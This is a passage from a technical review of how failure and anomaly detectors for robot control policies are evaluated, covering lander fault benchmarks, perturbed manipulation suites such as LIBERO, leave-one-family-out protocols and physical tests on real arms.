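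PEDM was not a useful alarm, despite its good AUROCs. Its threshold was preset to the highest score in a separate set of normal data, and few faulty steps exceeded it. When movements were exaggerated only while the main engine fired, PEDM didn't raise an alarm in any of the 20 flights. When all movements were exaggerated, it took 297 steps on average to raise one. The detector based on time-series features had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM for that fault, 0.899, but took only 27 steps.

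An early alarm doesn't prove that a detector has found the fault. On delayed readings, the time-series detector raised its first alarm after 73 steps on average, but its AUROC was 0.533, so its scores were almost the same with and without the delay.

Choosing the best of eight detectors for each fault also overstates what any one robot could achieve, because nobody can choose the best detector for a fault they have not foreseen. PEDM had the highest average AUROC over the nine faults (0.874), so it would be a natural choice for a robot with room for only one detector. But the same type of detector performed close to chance on most of the correlated noise that Nasvytis and colleagues tested, and OOD-RL-Bench has no fault of that kind.

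### Severity

The AUROC of 0.927 for exaggerated movements depends heavily on how exaggerated they are. At severity s, the simulator multiplies each change in the lander's state by 1 + 1.5s. Mittag and colleagues repeated the test with PEDM at five severities.

| Severity | Each change multiplied by | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 69.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 56.4% |
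| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 39.7% |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 28.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 17.0% |

The headline figure is for the strongest setting. If 90% of such faults in real use had a severity of 0.1 and the other 10% a severity of 0.8, the average AUROC would be 0.64.

Faults are also hard to compare because the severity scale means something different for each one. A severity of 0.5 can mean noise half as large as a reading's normal variation, a delay of five steps, or movements multiplied by 1.75. There is no reason to think these are equally serious. A fault can therefore seem easy to detect partly because the testers chose a strong version of it.

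Stronger faults are sometimes harder to detect. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used Pong to test a detector that measures disagreement between several copies of the policy's network. Its best AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.83 as they increased the random noise in the image, but fell from 0.91 to 0.84 as they increased the blur and from 0.82 to 0.63 as they made the pixels coarser.

The severity of a fault can change which detector performs better. Nasvytis and colleagues found that DEXTER had a higher AUROC than PEDM on minor versions of four of the five standard cart-pole faults, but PEDM scored higher on severe versions of all five. DEXTER also scored lower on most of the severe faults than on the minor ones. They attribute the pattern to DEXTER's need for a longer stretch of data.

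### High scores with no fault present

A landing changes as it goes on, and the scores of many detectors change with it, even when nothing is wrong. If the normal scores for the AUROC come from the part of each run before the fault begins, the AUROC may partly reflect this change rather than the fault.

Mittag and colleagues measured this effect by taking fault-free flights and labelling every step after step 166 as abnormal. A detector that responds only to faults should score about 0.5. Lyapunov divergence, a detector that measures how quickly similar flights drift apart, scored 0.812. Five of the other seven detectors, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

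Even a "detector" that ignores the robot and just counts the steps since the start of the run can get a perfect AUROC of 1. If each fault lasts until the end of the run, every abnormal step gets a higher score than every earlier normal step. Starting the fault at a random time doesn't change this result if testers calculate the AUROC separately for each run, as Danesh and Fern did.

The number alone cannot rule out an effect of elapsed time, particularly for detectors that add up scores from the start of a run, but this doesn't mean that their detectors were only tracking time.

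Mittag and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each faulty flight with a normal flight that has the same random seed (the number that determines the simulator's random events), using only scores from the same time steps. The clock then scores 0.5. The average score over the nine faults falls from 0.901 to 0.539 for Lyapunov divergence and from 0.935 to 0.874 for PEDM.

The comparison is less exact for live faults. A stuck engine may keep the lander in the air after its normal counterpart has landed, and the detector can score well by responding to that difference. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include such consequences because they are part of a fault's effect.

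The starting time also affects how strong a fault becomes before the flight ends. In the test where movements become increasingly exaggerated, the fault takes 200 steps to reach full strength. If it began at step 400 of a 500-step flight, it would reach only half strength. Every step after the start counts as abnormal, including the first few, when the lander's movements barely differ from normal. An earlier start therefore gives the full-strength fault more weight in the result.

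### Test suites for manipulation policies

Landers and cart-poles have a handful of readings, but many newer robot arms use vision-language-action models, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction. LIBERO, a common simulated benchmark for these models, consists of tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus perturb these tasks. Colosseum V2, another suite for manipulation policies, has 19 perturbations.

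LIBERO-PRO can be used to compare perturbation families. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) used three: moved objects, a changed visual background, and objects with a different colour, texture or size. They applied each to four groups of tasks, with 500 rollouts for each of the 12 combinations.

Lee and Har's detector, PFD, makes small random changes to the weights of the policy's network. It compares the actions proposed by the original policy with those from four altered copies, and treats disagreement as a sign of likely failure. Lee and Har chose the size of the weight changes on unperturbed LIBERO tasks and set the threshold on successful unperturbed rollouts, so neither step used the three perturbation families.

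The table gives the average AUROC for each family, calculated from the results that Lee and Har report for the 12 combinations. Action sampling and action entropy measure how much the unaltered policy's actions vary across several plans it generates for the same situation. Random network distillation and distance to clusters are novelty detectors that work on the policy's internal features.

| Detector | Moved objects | Changed background | Changed objects | Range over 12 combinations |
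|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFD | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.64 to 0.96 |
| Action entropy | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.43 to 0.95 |
| Action sampling | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.48 to 0.95 |
| Random network distillation | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.97 |
| Distance to clusters | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.36 to 0.95 |

PFD's averages for the three families differ by 0.08. Within the moved-object family, however, its AUROC was 0.961 on tasks about spatial relations and 0.640 on tasks about handling different objects. A good result for moved objects in one group of tasks is therefore weak evidence of a good result in another.

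Lee and Har put the two novelty detectors at a disadvantage by comparing failed rollouts with successful ones under the same perturbation. Both kinds of rollout were unfamiliar, so novelty was little help in telling them apart. In the worst case, the distance to clusters had an AUROC of 0.362, so it usually rated successful rollouts as more novel than failed ones. Comparing perturbed rollouts with unperturbed ones would test novelty detection more directly.

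Some of the figures also depend on very few failures. With changed objects in the spatial tasks, the policy succeeded in 97.8% of its 500 rollouts, so the highest AUROC in the comparison, 0.968 for random network distillation, is based on just 11 failures.

In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of two detectors on LIBERO-Plus. The first measures how far the policy's last-layer features are from those produced by its training data. The second relies on how these policies plan: they plan several movements at a time, carry out the first few and then plan again. It compares the unused part of the old plan with the start of the new one, since a policy that keeps changing its plan may be about to fail. The combined system raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

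Seligmann and colleagues tested two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, on four groups of tasks and calibrated the thresholds in the same way for both. The feature detector caught every failed rollout of X-VLA in all four groups, but only 20% to 44% of the failed rollouts of π0.5.

The ranking of the detectors changed too. The STAC detector generates many plans at each step and compares how their overlapping parts are distributed. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise the alarms are as the detection rate rises. By this measure, STAC came first of six on X-VLA, with an average of 1.00 after rounding, and last on π0.5, with 0.45. The combined system was more consistent, averaging 0.94 on X-VLA and 0.72 on π0.5.

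A policy can also fail without raising either of VLA-FAIL's two scores. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Its features may look ordinary, and its plans may agree with one another.

Results from simulation did not carry over reliably to physical robots. When Seligmann and colleagues trained X-VLA for six tasks on a real arm, STAC came last on five of them and first on the sixth. Lee and Har trained a real arm to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. Random network distillation had an AUROC of 0.948 and PFD had 0.862, although PFD had been well ahead on average in simulation.

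PFD's main setting, the strength of the weight changes, did not transfer to the real arm either. Lee and Har set it to 0.6 in simulation. On the real arm, with the familiar green cup, the AUROC was highest at a strength of 0.1 and fell to 0.40 at 0.3. Lee and Har had to choose the strength again, using 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts from the real robot.

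## Experiments that leave one family out

Lee and Har used ten failed rollouts on the real arm to help choose PFD's main setting, so those rollouts can't also serve as a held-out test. But developers rarely have enough kinds of perturbation to set some aside permanently. A leave-one-family-out test avoids the need to do so by repeating the development several times, leaving out a different family each time and testing on it.

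### The protocol

Suppose the coffee arm's engineers have five families of perturbation: dim light, added payload, sensor noise, delayed images and reworded instructions.

1. List the families, and fix their severities and the rule for which rollouts should raise an alarm.
2. Hold out one family, say delayed images, and set aside some normal rollouts for the final scoring.
3. Fit the detector, tune its settings and choose between rival detectors, using only the other four families and the remaining normal rollouts.
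4. Set the threshold from the same data, for a chosen limit on false alarms.
5. Score the finished detector once, on the delayed images and on the normal rollouts from step 2.
6. Return delayed images to the pool, hold out the next family, and start again from an unfitted detector.
7. Report the detection rate for each family, the worst of these rates, and the false alarm rate.

If the engineers adjust the detector because they dislike its score in step 5, then score it again, they have used the delayed images to develop it. They have also done so if they skip part of step 6 and keep a setting they chose in an earlier round, when delayed images were in the pool.

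The worst rate is worth reporting because nobody knows how often each kind of condition will occur in deployment. Suppose the detection rate is 95% for four of the families and 20% for the fifth, delayed images. The average is 80%, but an owner whose only problem is a slow camera link gets a detection rate of 20%. If every condition in deployment were as detectable as one of the five held-out families, the overall rate could not fall below the worst of the five in any mix, but a sixth kind of condition could be harder to detect than any of them.

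The engineers will probably ship none of the five detectors this procedure produces. They will instead develop a final version using all five families, which leaves no family to test it on. The scores therefore measure the development method more than the product. The final version may even be worse than the five, because experiments on images show that having more families to learn from sometimes makes a detector worse.

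The engineers can also score each detector on new rollouts from the four families it was developed with. They can then compare the delayed-image score from the round that held out that family with the scores from the rounds that included it. The difference estimates how much foreseeing that family helps.

### Detectors that learn only from normal data

Engineers fit many robot detectors without abnormal examples, so holding out a family affects only the tuning, the choice of detector, and the threshold. If they use only normal data for these steps too, every family is already held out, and all five rounds produce the same detector. For such detectors, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) reduces the procedure to fitting the detector once and then scoring it on each abnormal dataset in turn.

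Known families can most easily influence the test when engineers choose between detectors. The lander results in OOD-RL-Bench, by Mittag and colleagues, can illustrate this. Suppose engineers know of three sensor faults: random noise, readings that drop to zero, and readings shuffled in time. In each round, they hold out one fault and compare the benchmark's eight detectors, all fitted on normal flights, on the other two. They pick the detector with the highest AUROC on those two faults.

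| Held-out fault | Faults used to choose | Chosen detector | AUROC on held-out fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Dropping to zero, shuffling | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Dropping to zero | Random noise, shuffling | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Shuffling | Random noise, dropping to zero | Time-series features | 0.999 |

Every round picks the same detector, because it came first on all three faults, and its lowest AUROC is 0.998. But its AUROC is only 0.533 on delayed readings and 0.489 on a fault that exaggerates the lander's movements only while the main engine fires, which is about as good as guessing. PEDM, the detector that predicts the next state from the current state and action, has 0.697 and 0.636 on these two faults, so the engineers chose the worse detector for both even though they followed the protocol correctly.

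The chosen detector slides a window along the recording and computes statistics such as averages, variances and slopes. Noise, zeros and shuffling all make neighbouring readings jump about, which probably disturbs the same few statistics, so the three rounds were close to being the same test. Delayed readings remain as smooth as before.

If the engineers add the two hard faults as separate families, the average AUROC over five families is 0.80. If they treat the three easy faults as a single family, the average over three families is 0.67, even though no individual score has changed. The worst score is 0.489 under both groupings.

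### A third dataset

OD-test, an image benchmark from Shafaei and colleagues, formalized the idea of scoring detectors on a kind of anomaly absent from their development. The group objected that developers were training detectors to tell one normal dataset from one abnormal dataset and then testing them on the same pair. OD-test instead uses three datasets. In one round, handwritten digits might be the normal data, photographs the abnormal data for choosing the threshold and other settings, and pictures of clothing the abnormal data for the final score.

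They used seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise, and averaged the results over all 308 compatible trios. For comparison, they ran the older two-dataset test on all 46 compatible pairs. Normal and abnormal images carried equal weight, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The most direct approach is to train a neural network to distinguish the normal dataset from the abnormal one. This classifier was almost perfect on the two datasets it was trained on. On a third dataset, its accuracy averaged 68% with either of two standard network designs. If it still accepted nearly all the normal images, it rejected only about 36% of the new abnormal ones, since (100% + 36%) / 2 = 68%.

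Methods with more freedom to adapt to the known anomalies lost the most accuracy. A direct classifier can adjust every weight in a large network, whereas a method that rejects images when an existing classifier's confidence is low can adjust only the confidence threshold. But none of the methods did well on the more complex images. The best was ODIN, which rescales a classifier's confidence after slightly altering the image, and it averaged below 80% accuracy on them.

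OD-test is stricter than a leave-one-family-out test in one respect, because each detector gets only one abnormal dataset during development, whereas the coffee arm's engineers would have four families. Shafaei and colleagues recommend using the widest available variety of anomalies in practice. How much that helps depends on which anomalies the developers have.

### How known anomalies affect the detection of others

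Ye and colleagues measured this dependence directly. They compared two detectors, one trained on normal data alone and one that also learned from labelled anomalies. They set both thresholds for the same false alarm rate and defined the relative scoring bias as the difference in detection rate:

relative scoring bias = detection rate with known anomalies − detection rate without them

A positive value means that the known anomalies helped. The value can differ for each kind of anomaly in the test.

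In one experiment, Ye and colleagues trained two detectors on 6,000 pictures of tops, which served as the normal data. The reference detector, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map normal images close to a fixed point and uses the distance from that point as the anomaly score. Deep SAD also pushes labelled anomalies away from the point. For these, they used 600 pictures from one other class of clothing. They set the detectors' thresholds for a false alarm rate of 5%.

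The table gives average detection rates. Its second column shows how much each class differs from shirts, measured as a distance between images. The last column is for a version of Deep SAD trained on equal parts shirts and sneakers.

| Test class | Distance from shirts | Tops only | Tops and shirts | Tops and sneakers | Tops, shirts and sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 0 | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
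| Pullovers | 0.01 | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coats | 0.01 | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dresses | 0.04 | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bags | 0.04 | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 0.06 | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 0.08 | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 0.09 | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneakers | 0.10 | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Learning from shirts raised the detection rate for coats by 78 percentage points and lowered the rate for boots by 63. The average over the eight classes that were new to the detector rose only from 38% to 40%, so reporting the average alone would make it seem that the shirts had almost no effect.

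Using sneakers as the known anomalies did much less damage. It improved detection of other footwear and bags and changed little for the remaining classes. Ye and colleagues link this to the distance between the known anomalies and the normal data. Shirts look much more like tops than sneakers do, so the network has to change its scores a great deal to separate shirts from tops, and the change affects other classes unevenly.

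With both kinds of anomaly, the average over the seven remaining classes rose from 35% to 66%, but the rate for trousers, the worst case, fell from 32% to 5%. Because wider variety can make some cases worse, engineers can't assume that a final detector developed with every family will be at least as good as the versions they tested.

Recordings of mobile-phone radio signals showed a pattern similar to that in the clothing data. A detector trained on normal use caught 99% of two wideband attacks and at most 3% of two narrowband attacks. After training on one of the narrowband attacks, it caught 99% of that attack and 93% of the other, but only 50% and 38% of the wideband attacks.

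*Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment with coloured digits. Red digits were normal, and so was the digit one in any colour. A classifier trained with only blue anomalies had an AUROC of 75% on the full set of anomalies. Another classifier, trained with letters in seven colours as stand-in anomalies, had 98%. Because these are two separate detectors, the gap measures the effect of narrow training data, not how much one detector's performance drops on unfamiliar anomalies.

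To see what had gone wrong, Liznerski and colleagues trained a second network to alter each anomaly until the detector classified it as normal. For the detector trained on letters, the altered images were red digits or ones, as they should be. For the other detector, only the blue anomalies turned into roughly normal digits, and others, such as a cyan five or a yellow eight, did not. This suggests that the detector had mostly learned to flag the colour blue.

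### Robot policies under new perturbations

The closest robot counterpart is a study of OpenVLA, an openly released vision-language-action policy. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran the policy on five simulated household tasks, 20 times each, and recorded the activations of part of its network at every step. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these activations to compute the probability that a failure is near. They left the policy unchanged throughout.

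A probe was fitted on rollouts in which a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. This occlusion cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed rollouts, the probe's AUROC for distinguishing the last 15 steps before a failure from earlier steps was 0.972. When the probe was applied without refitting to camera jitter, which shifts the whole image and leaves a black border, its AUROC was 0.689.

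The drop of 0.283 reflects more than the change of perturbation. The occlusion rollouts used for scoring had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as those used for fitting, so the score of 0.972 partly reflects memorization. Scoring the probe on occluded rollouts with new starting positions would show how much. The jitter rollouts also repeated the tasks and starting positions, so even 0.689 may be too high for an unfamiliar scene. Mahato and Ren also can't rule out that the probe tracks progress through the task. A step counter, which measures only that, did well in the lander tests.

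The AUROC of Mahato and Ren's cruder score fell much less, from 0.654 on occlusion to 0.635 on jitter. This score measures how far each step's activations lie along the line between the average activations of failed rollouts and those of successful ones. As in OD-test, the method with more freedom to fit the known condition dropped more in AUROC on the new one, though here it still scored slightly higher.

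Their other new perturbation, a shift in the image's colours, caused no failures in 100 rollouts, so they could not compute an AUROC. The lack of failures is odd, because the policy failed in 43 of 100 rollouts with unaltered images. A family can only test a failure detector if it sometimes makes the policy fail. Engineers who choose severities in advance may find that a family causes no failures, and choosing new severities after seeing the results makes the test less independent.

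The probe was not a usable alarm either, despite its good ranking. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on unperturbed rollouts, it raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings in each of those rollouts.

### Training on two perturbations, testing on many

SAFE, a failure detector from 2025, also takes a policy's internal features and returns a risk of failure at each step. It is trained on successful and failed rollouts, and its threshold, set by conformal prediction, changes over the course of the task. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) kept this design and added perturbed rollouts to both the training and calibration data. In simulation, the perturbations were extra objects on the table and reworded instructions. They then tested the detector on 2,406 rollouts per policy from LIBERO-Plus, the suite of perturbed tasks that Seligmann and colleagues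 also used.

The table gives their results for three policies. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. The last column gives the F1 of an alarm that goes off in every rollout.

| Policy | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | F1, constant alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
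| π0, real arm | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Rajaprakash and colleagues computed what they call ROC-AUC differently from the usual AUROC, so their several values below 0.5 do not necessarily mean worse than guessing. They varied the conformal false alarm limit, measured the detection rate and false alarm rate at each setting, and took the area under the resulting part of the curve. A constant alarm has an area of 0.0000 in their results but would have 0.5 on a complete curve, so the area seems to cover only the false alarm rates that the settings produced.

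For example, suppose a detector's settings give false alarm rates from 20% to 60%, with a detection rate of 90% throughout. The area is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is a good result because guessing would give 0.16 over the same range. But a detector can also increase its area by covering a wider range of false alarm rates, and some of SAFECAST's advantage may come from that.

SAFECAST also beat SAFE in all four settings on F1, which doesn't have this problem. For π0 on the real arm, however, both scored well below the constant alarm. Even at its most sensitive setting, SAFECAST had an F1 of only 0.67, compared with 0.73 for the constant alarm. The training set for that policy had only 44 ordinary and 32 perturbed rollouts.

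The more the test conditions overlap with the training conditions, the less these results show about new conditions. On the real arm, the training and calibration data included clutter, distracting objects, reworded instructions and a few new objects and tasks. The test conditions also included clutter, new objects and new tasks, plus changes in lighting and in the arm's starting position, which the training list does not mention. The headline scores pool all the test conditions, so they can't show whether SAFECAST improved on lighting or only on clutter. The simulation scores likewise pool everything in LIBERO-Plus. The gains are good evidence that training on likely perturbations helps with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, but weaker evidence that it helps with the unfamiliar ones alone.

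Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried a wider range of perturbations: three kinds of lighting, three table surfaces, instructions in the passive voice, and instructions such as not to place the bowl anywhere except on the plate. Pooling all of these generally gave worse results than the original two perturbations, though the area for π0 improved.

The pools, as the paper lists them, leave out the original extra objects and reworded instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that adding perturbations is harmful. Extra objects may resemble the LIBERO-Plus tests more closely than a red tabletop does. Within a single family, such as lighting, pooling the variations did as well as or better than using any one of them.

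### New tasks instead of new perturbations

Robot researchers more often hold out tasks than perturbations. They might train a detector on rollouts of an arm stacking blocks, then test it on rollouts of the arm putting away dishes. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested at least 12 detectors this way in each simulated comparison, including two versions of SAFE and their own detector, Hide-and-Seek.

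SAFE's training treats every step of a failed rollout as a failure, although the arm may have worked normally until the last moment. Hide-and-Seek's training instead pushes the highest score in each failed rollout above the highest score in successful ones. It also finds where a failed rollout's score rises most sharply and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. Hide-and-Seek does both without requiring anyone to mark when the failure began.

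Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the true negative rate. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results from a real robot arm on two groups of tasks. The first version of SAFE scores each step separately, while the second also uses information from earlier steps. Mahalanobis distance is a novelty score that measures how far features are from typical ones, allowing for their usual spread.

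| Detector | CUBE, seen tasks | CUBE, unseen tasks | KITCHEN, seen tasks | KITCHEN, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, single steps | 0.992 | 0.797 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| SAFE, with memory | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.846 | 0.595 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.683 | 0.681 | 0.779 | 0.630 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.966 | 0.914 | 0.968 | 0.972 |

The single-step version of SAFE lost 20 points on unseen CUBE tasks but gained 9 on unseen KITCHEN tasks. Unfamiliarity can't help a detector, so the gain must have another cause, perhaps that failures on the unseen kitchen tasks are more obvious. But the version of SAFE with a memory lost 25 points on the same split, so no simple ranking of the tasks by difficulty explains both results. Chance may also play a part, since the averages cover only three random seeds.

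Results in simulation are also mixed. On VLABench, a simulated set of manipulation tasks, a nearest-neighbour novelty score rose from 0.535 on seen tasks to 0.704 on unseen ones, while single-step SAFE fell from 0.788 to 0.641. With OpenVLA on LIBERO tasks, single-step SAFE fell from 0.823 to 0.775 and Mahalanobis distance from 0.670 to 0.513, which is hardly better than guessing.

A detector's scores on seen and unseen tasks may differ because the tasks themselves differ, not only because some are new. Developers can solve this by holding out each task in one round and keeping it in the others. They can then compare the detector's scores on the same task, such as the dishes, with and without holding it out.

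Holding out tasks is also a narrower test than holding out perturbations, because the arm, cameras and lighting can all stay the same. Rajaprakash and colleagues chose LIBERO-Plus for this reason, noting that SAFE's original evaluation took its seen and unseen tasks from the same distribution.

### How a held-out family leaks into development

A family can influence a detector without supplying any training data, most often because it resembles a family that the developers kept. In the clothing experiment, a detector whose training included shirts caught 92% of the held-out coats, while the detector trained on tops alone caught only 14%. The three lander faults in the worked example raise the same problem.

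Developers can reduce this kind of leakage by grouping families that work in similar ways and holding out the whole group. They can also measure similarity, as Ye and colleagues did with distances between images. But a detector may perform very differently on families that seem alike to an engineer. Shuffled readings and delayed readings both change only the timing of the data, yet the time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.999 on one and 0.533 on the other. Strict separation is also not always more realistic, because some unforeseen conditions will resemble known ones. A test that removes every resemblance will underestimate how well the detector handles those conditions. Nobody knows what share of unforeseen conditions resemble known ones.

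What the designers already know is harder to remove. Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER after concluding that existing detectors would miss correlated noise, so its good scores on correlated noise show that the design worked but aren't evidence that it handles surprises. A team that knows it will face delayed images may include a timing check, even if it never fits the detector to a delayed image. The team can freeze and publish the detector before anyone picks the test families, or let outsiders pick them in secret. Neither step removes common knowledge, because most robotics researchers expect noise, poor light and clutter, and an outsider is likely to think of them too.

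Tuning on test results can inflate a score even when every version of the detector is equally good. Suppose 20 versions each catch 70% of failures in the long run, and engineers test each one on a separate set of 50 failed rollouts. The best of the 20 will score about 82% on average, by luck alone. Park and colleagues report that for π0 they chose the loss settings with the highest balanced accuracy averaged over seen and unseen tasks, so results on the unseen tasks appear to have influenced the design. Any inflation is probably small, since the accuracy stayed within 4% of its mean for all the settings they tried.

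The standard remedy is to nest a second rotation inside the first. With delayed images held out, the engineers would tune the coffee arm's detector by holding out each of the other four families in turn, and only then score it on delayed images. Five families require 20 such tuning rounds, plus five final fits. This keeps the held-out family from influencing tuning for the first set of results. But if the team revises the detector after a poor final score, delayed images become a development family, and the next test needs a new one.

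A whole field can tune on test results without any one team doing so. Five of the robot studies described so far, including those of Lee and Har and of Seligmann and colleagues, used LIBERO or one of its variants. Researchers build on methods that scored well there and drop those that didn't, so later detectors can suit the benchmark's perturbations even if each team holds out its families correctly. Benchmark organisers can limit the number of submissions, keep some tests secret and replace old families with new ones. However, new families take effort to build and stay new only until the results are public. If they come from the same simulator, they also share its limits, so if it doesn't model frayed cables, no family can include one.

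Finally, information about a held-out family can reach the detector through the policy. Detectors such as SAFE and the OpenVLA probe take their input from a policy that other people have already trained, often on very large datasets. OpenVLA, for instance, includes two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which were trained on huge numbers of pictures before being connected to a robot. Those pictures surely include dim rooms and cluttered tables, so the detector's input features may already represent dim light well even if its developers hold it out. The policy may also cope with the change, leaving few failures to detect.

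Developers can't tell from a good score whether the held-out condition was new to the policy or only to the detector, and an unforeseen condition may be new to both. They can look for the condition in the policy's training data, where those data are public, or train a smaller policy without it. Testing the same detector on several policies with different training also helps to show how far its score depends on the policy. However, a small policy trained from scratch is a poor substitute for the one customers will use, because it lacks the large policy's broad experience, which is a real advantage in deployment too.

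## Physical perturbation tests on real robots

On a real robot, engineers choose the perturbation, as they do in simulation, but its consequences depend on real materials, motors and cameras, and can include effects that nobody specified. However, someone has to set up the scene, watch each rollout and put everything back afterwards, so most physical tests have tens of rollouts, while simulated ones can have thousands.

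### How engineers stage a perturbation

The simplest physical perturbations change the scene. To test the coffee arm, engineers might move the cup, swap the pot for a taller one, switch off a lamp or turn a camera by a few degrees. They can also change the robot's body or its contact with objects by strapping a weight to the forearm, oiling the pot's handle so that it slips, pushing the arm while it pours or disabling one of its motors. With a motor disabled, the arm could drop a pot of hot coffee, so a cautious team would use cold water or limit the motor's force instead of disabling it.

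The severity of each perturbation must be measured so that others can repeat the test. An added load, for example, should be described as 300 grams strapped 10 centimetres from the wrist rather than as "a heavier arm". Hand pushes vary between rollouts, but a weight swung from a fixed height delivers roughly the same push each time.

If the engineers run every normal rollout in the morning and every perturbed one in the afternoon, a detector may separate the two groups by sunlight or motor temperature rather than by the perturbation. Alternating normal and perturbed rollouts removes most of this problem.

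The timing and visibility of a change affect what the test can measure. A moved cup is visible in the first image, so the detector could raise an alarm before the arm moves. A push happens mid-rollout, so engineers can measure the delay before the alarm. The wind that Farid and colleagues blew at a drone did not appear in the depth images, so a detector could pick it up only through its effect on the flight.

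### Side effects, slow detectors and cautious operators

In some rollouts of their rope test, Römer and colleagues rotated the rope about its own axis before the arm began to fold it into a pretzel. The rope bends more easily in some directions than in others, so a rotated rope sprang back towards its old shape after the arm had put it down. Nothing in the starting image showed that this would happen. A simulator would reproduce the effect only if its model of the rope included the uneven stiffness.

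Real conditions also make it harder to tell success from failure. In the towel-folding study, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, many rollouts that succeeded under new conditions were slow or jerky. They had higher anomaly scores than ordinary successes, and the study suggests that some should perhaps count as failures.

A detector also has to run fast enough for the robot to use. In that study, STAC, which compares many sampled plans, took 1.45 seconds per step, while another score took about 0.04 seconds. The team could test STAC in simulation but left it out of the hardware experiments.

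Operators also affect how much of a failure is recorded. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) report that operators stopped a failing arm about two seconds after the attempt went wrong. As a result, only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with 64% to 66% for one of their simulated policies. Stopping early protects the robot, but it leaves the detector with less failure data to learn from and less time to raise an alarm.

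The perturbation itself is still planned, because a person decided to rotate the rope. An unplanned event during a test, such as a cable catching on the table, would be closer to an unknown unknown than anything on the test plan. Engineers may discard that rollout, fix the cable and repeat the test, but keeping the recording and scoring it separately would preserve rare evidence about unplanned events.

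### Detectors built from successful rollouts

Three well-known detectors need no examples of failure, so in principle every physical perturbation is new to them. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested the earliest, Sentinel, on a mobile robot that pushes a chair under a table. Sentinel combines STAC with a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. The team placed the chair in starting positions absent from the policy's training demonstrations, then scored Sentinel on 10 successful and 10 failed rollouts.

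| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Sentinel (both) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

Agia and colleagues call these failures unknown because Sentinel had no examples of them, but the researchers created the condition themselves by moving the chair.

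The tests also reflect the team's division of failures into two kinds. Agia and colleagues designed STAC for erratic failures, in which the policy keeps changing its plan, and the vision-language model for failures in which the policy acts consistently but makes no progress. In simulation, they chose some changes because they mainly caused the second kind. They define one category as the complement of the other, which should cover every failure, yet they acknowledge that the two may not be exhaustive. Both detectors would probably miss a coffee arm that fills the cup smoothly and on time, but with cold coffee.

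The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because Agia and colleagues set STAC's threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from only 10 successful rollouts. With 10 rollouts, conformal prediction can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

FAIL-Detect, the detector in the towel-folding study, uses a conformal threshold that varies over the course of the task. The study compared several candidate scores on a pair of robot arms with two tasks: folding a red towel twice, and righting a fallen cup before wiping up the spill. The number of failures in the table was calculated from the study's reported success rates.

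| Perturbation | Rollouts | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| A person pulls the towel after the first fold | 50 | 5 |
| The towel starts crumpled, with a spatula beside it | 50 | 21 |
| The towel for the spill is green, not white or grey | 50 | 30 |

The first condition was not entirely new, because the policy's training data included some recoveries from such disturbances. It also caused so few failures that each one changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

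The team tried two ways of setting the threshold. One used only successful rollouts from normal conditions, as a robot's owner would have to do for an unforeseen condition. With some scores, this threshold flagged every rollout in a perturbed condition, so the false alarm rate was 100%. The other method also calibrated on 14 to 30 successful rollouts from the perturbed condition itself, which no owner could do in advance. This generally worked better on the real arms, but a condition used to set the threshold no longer counts as held out.

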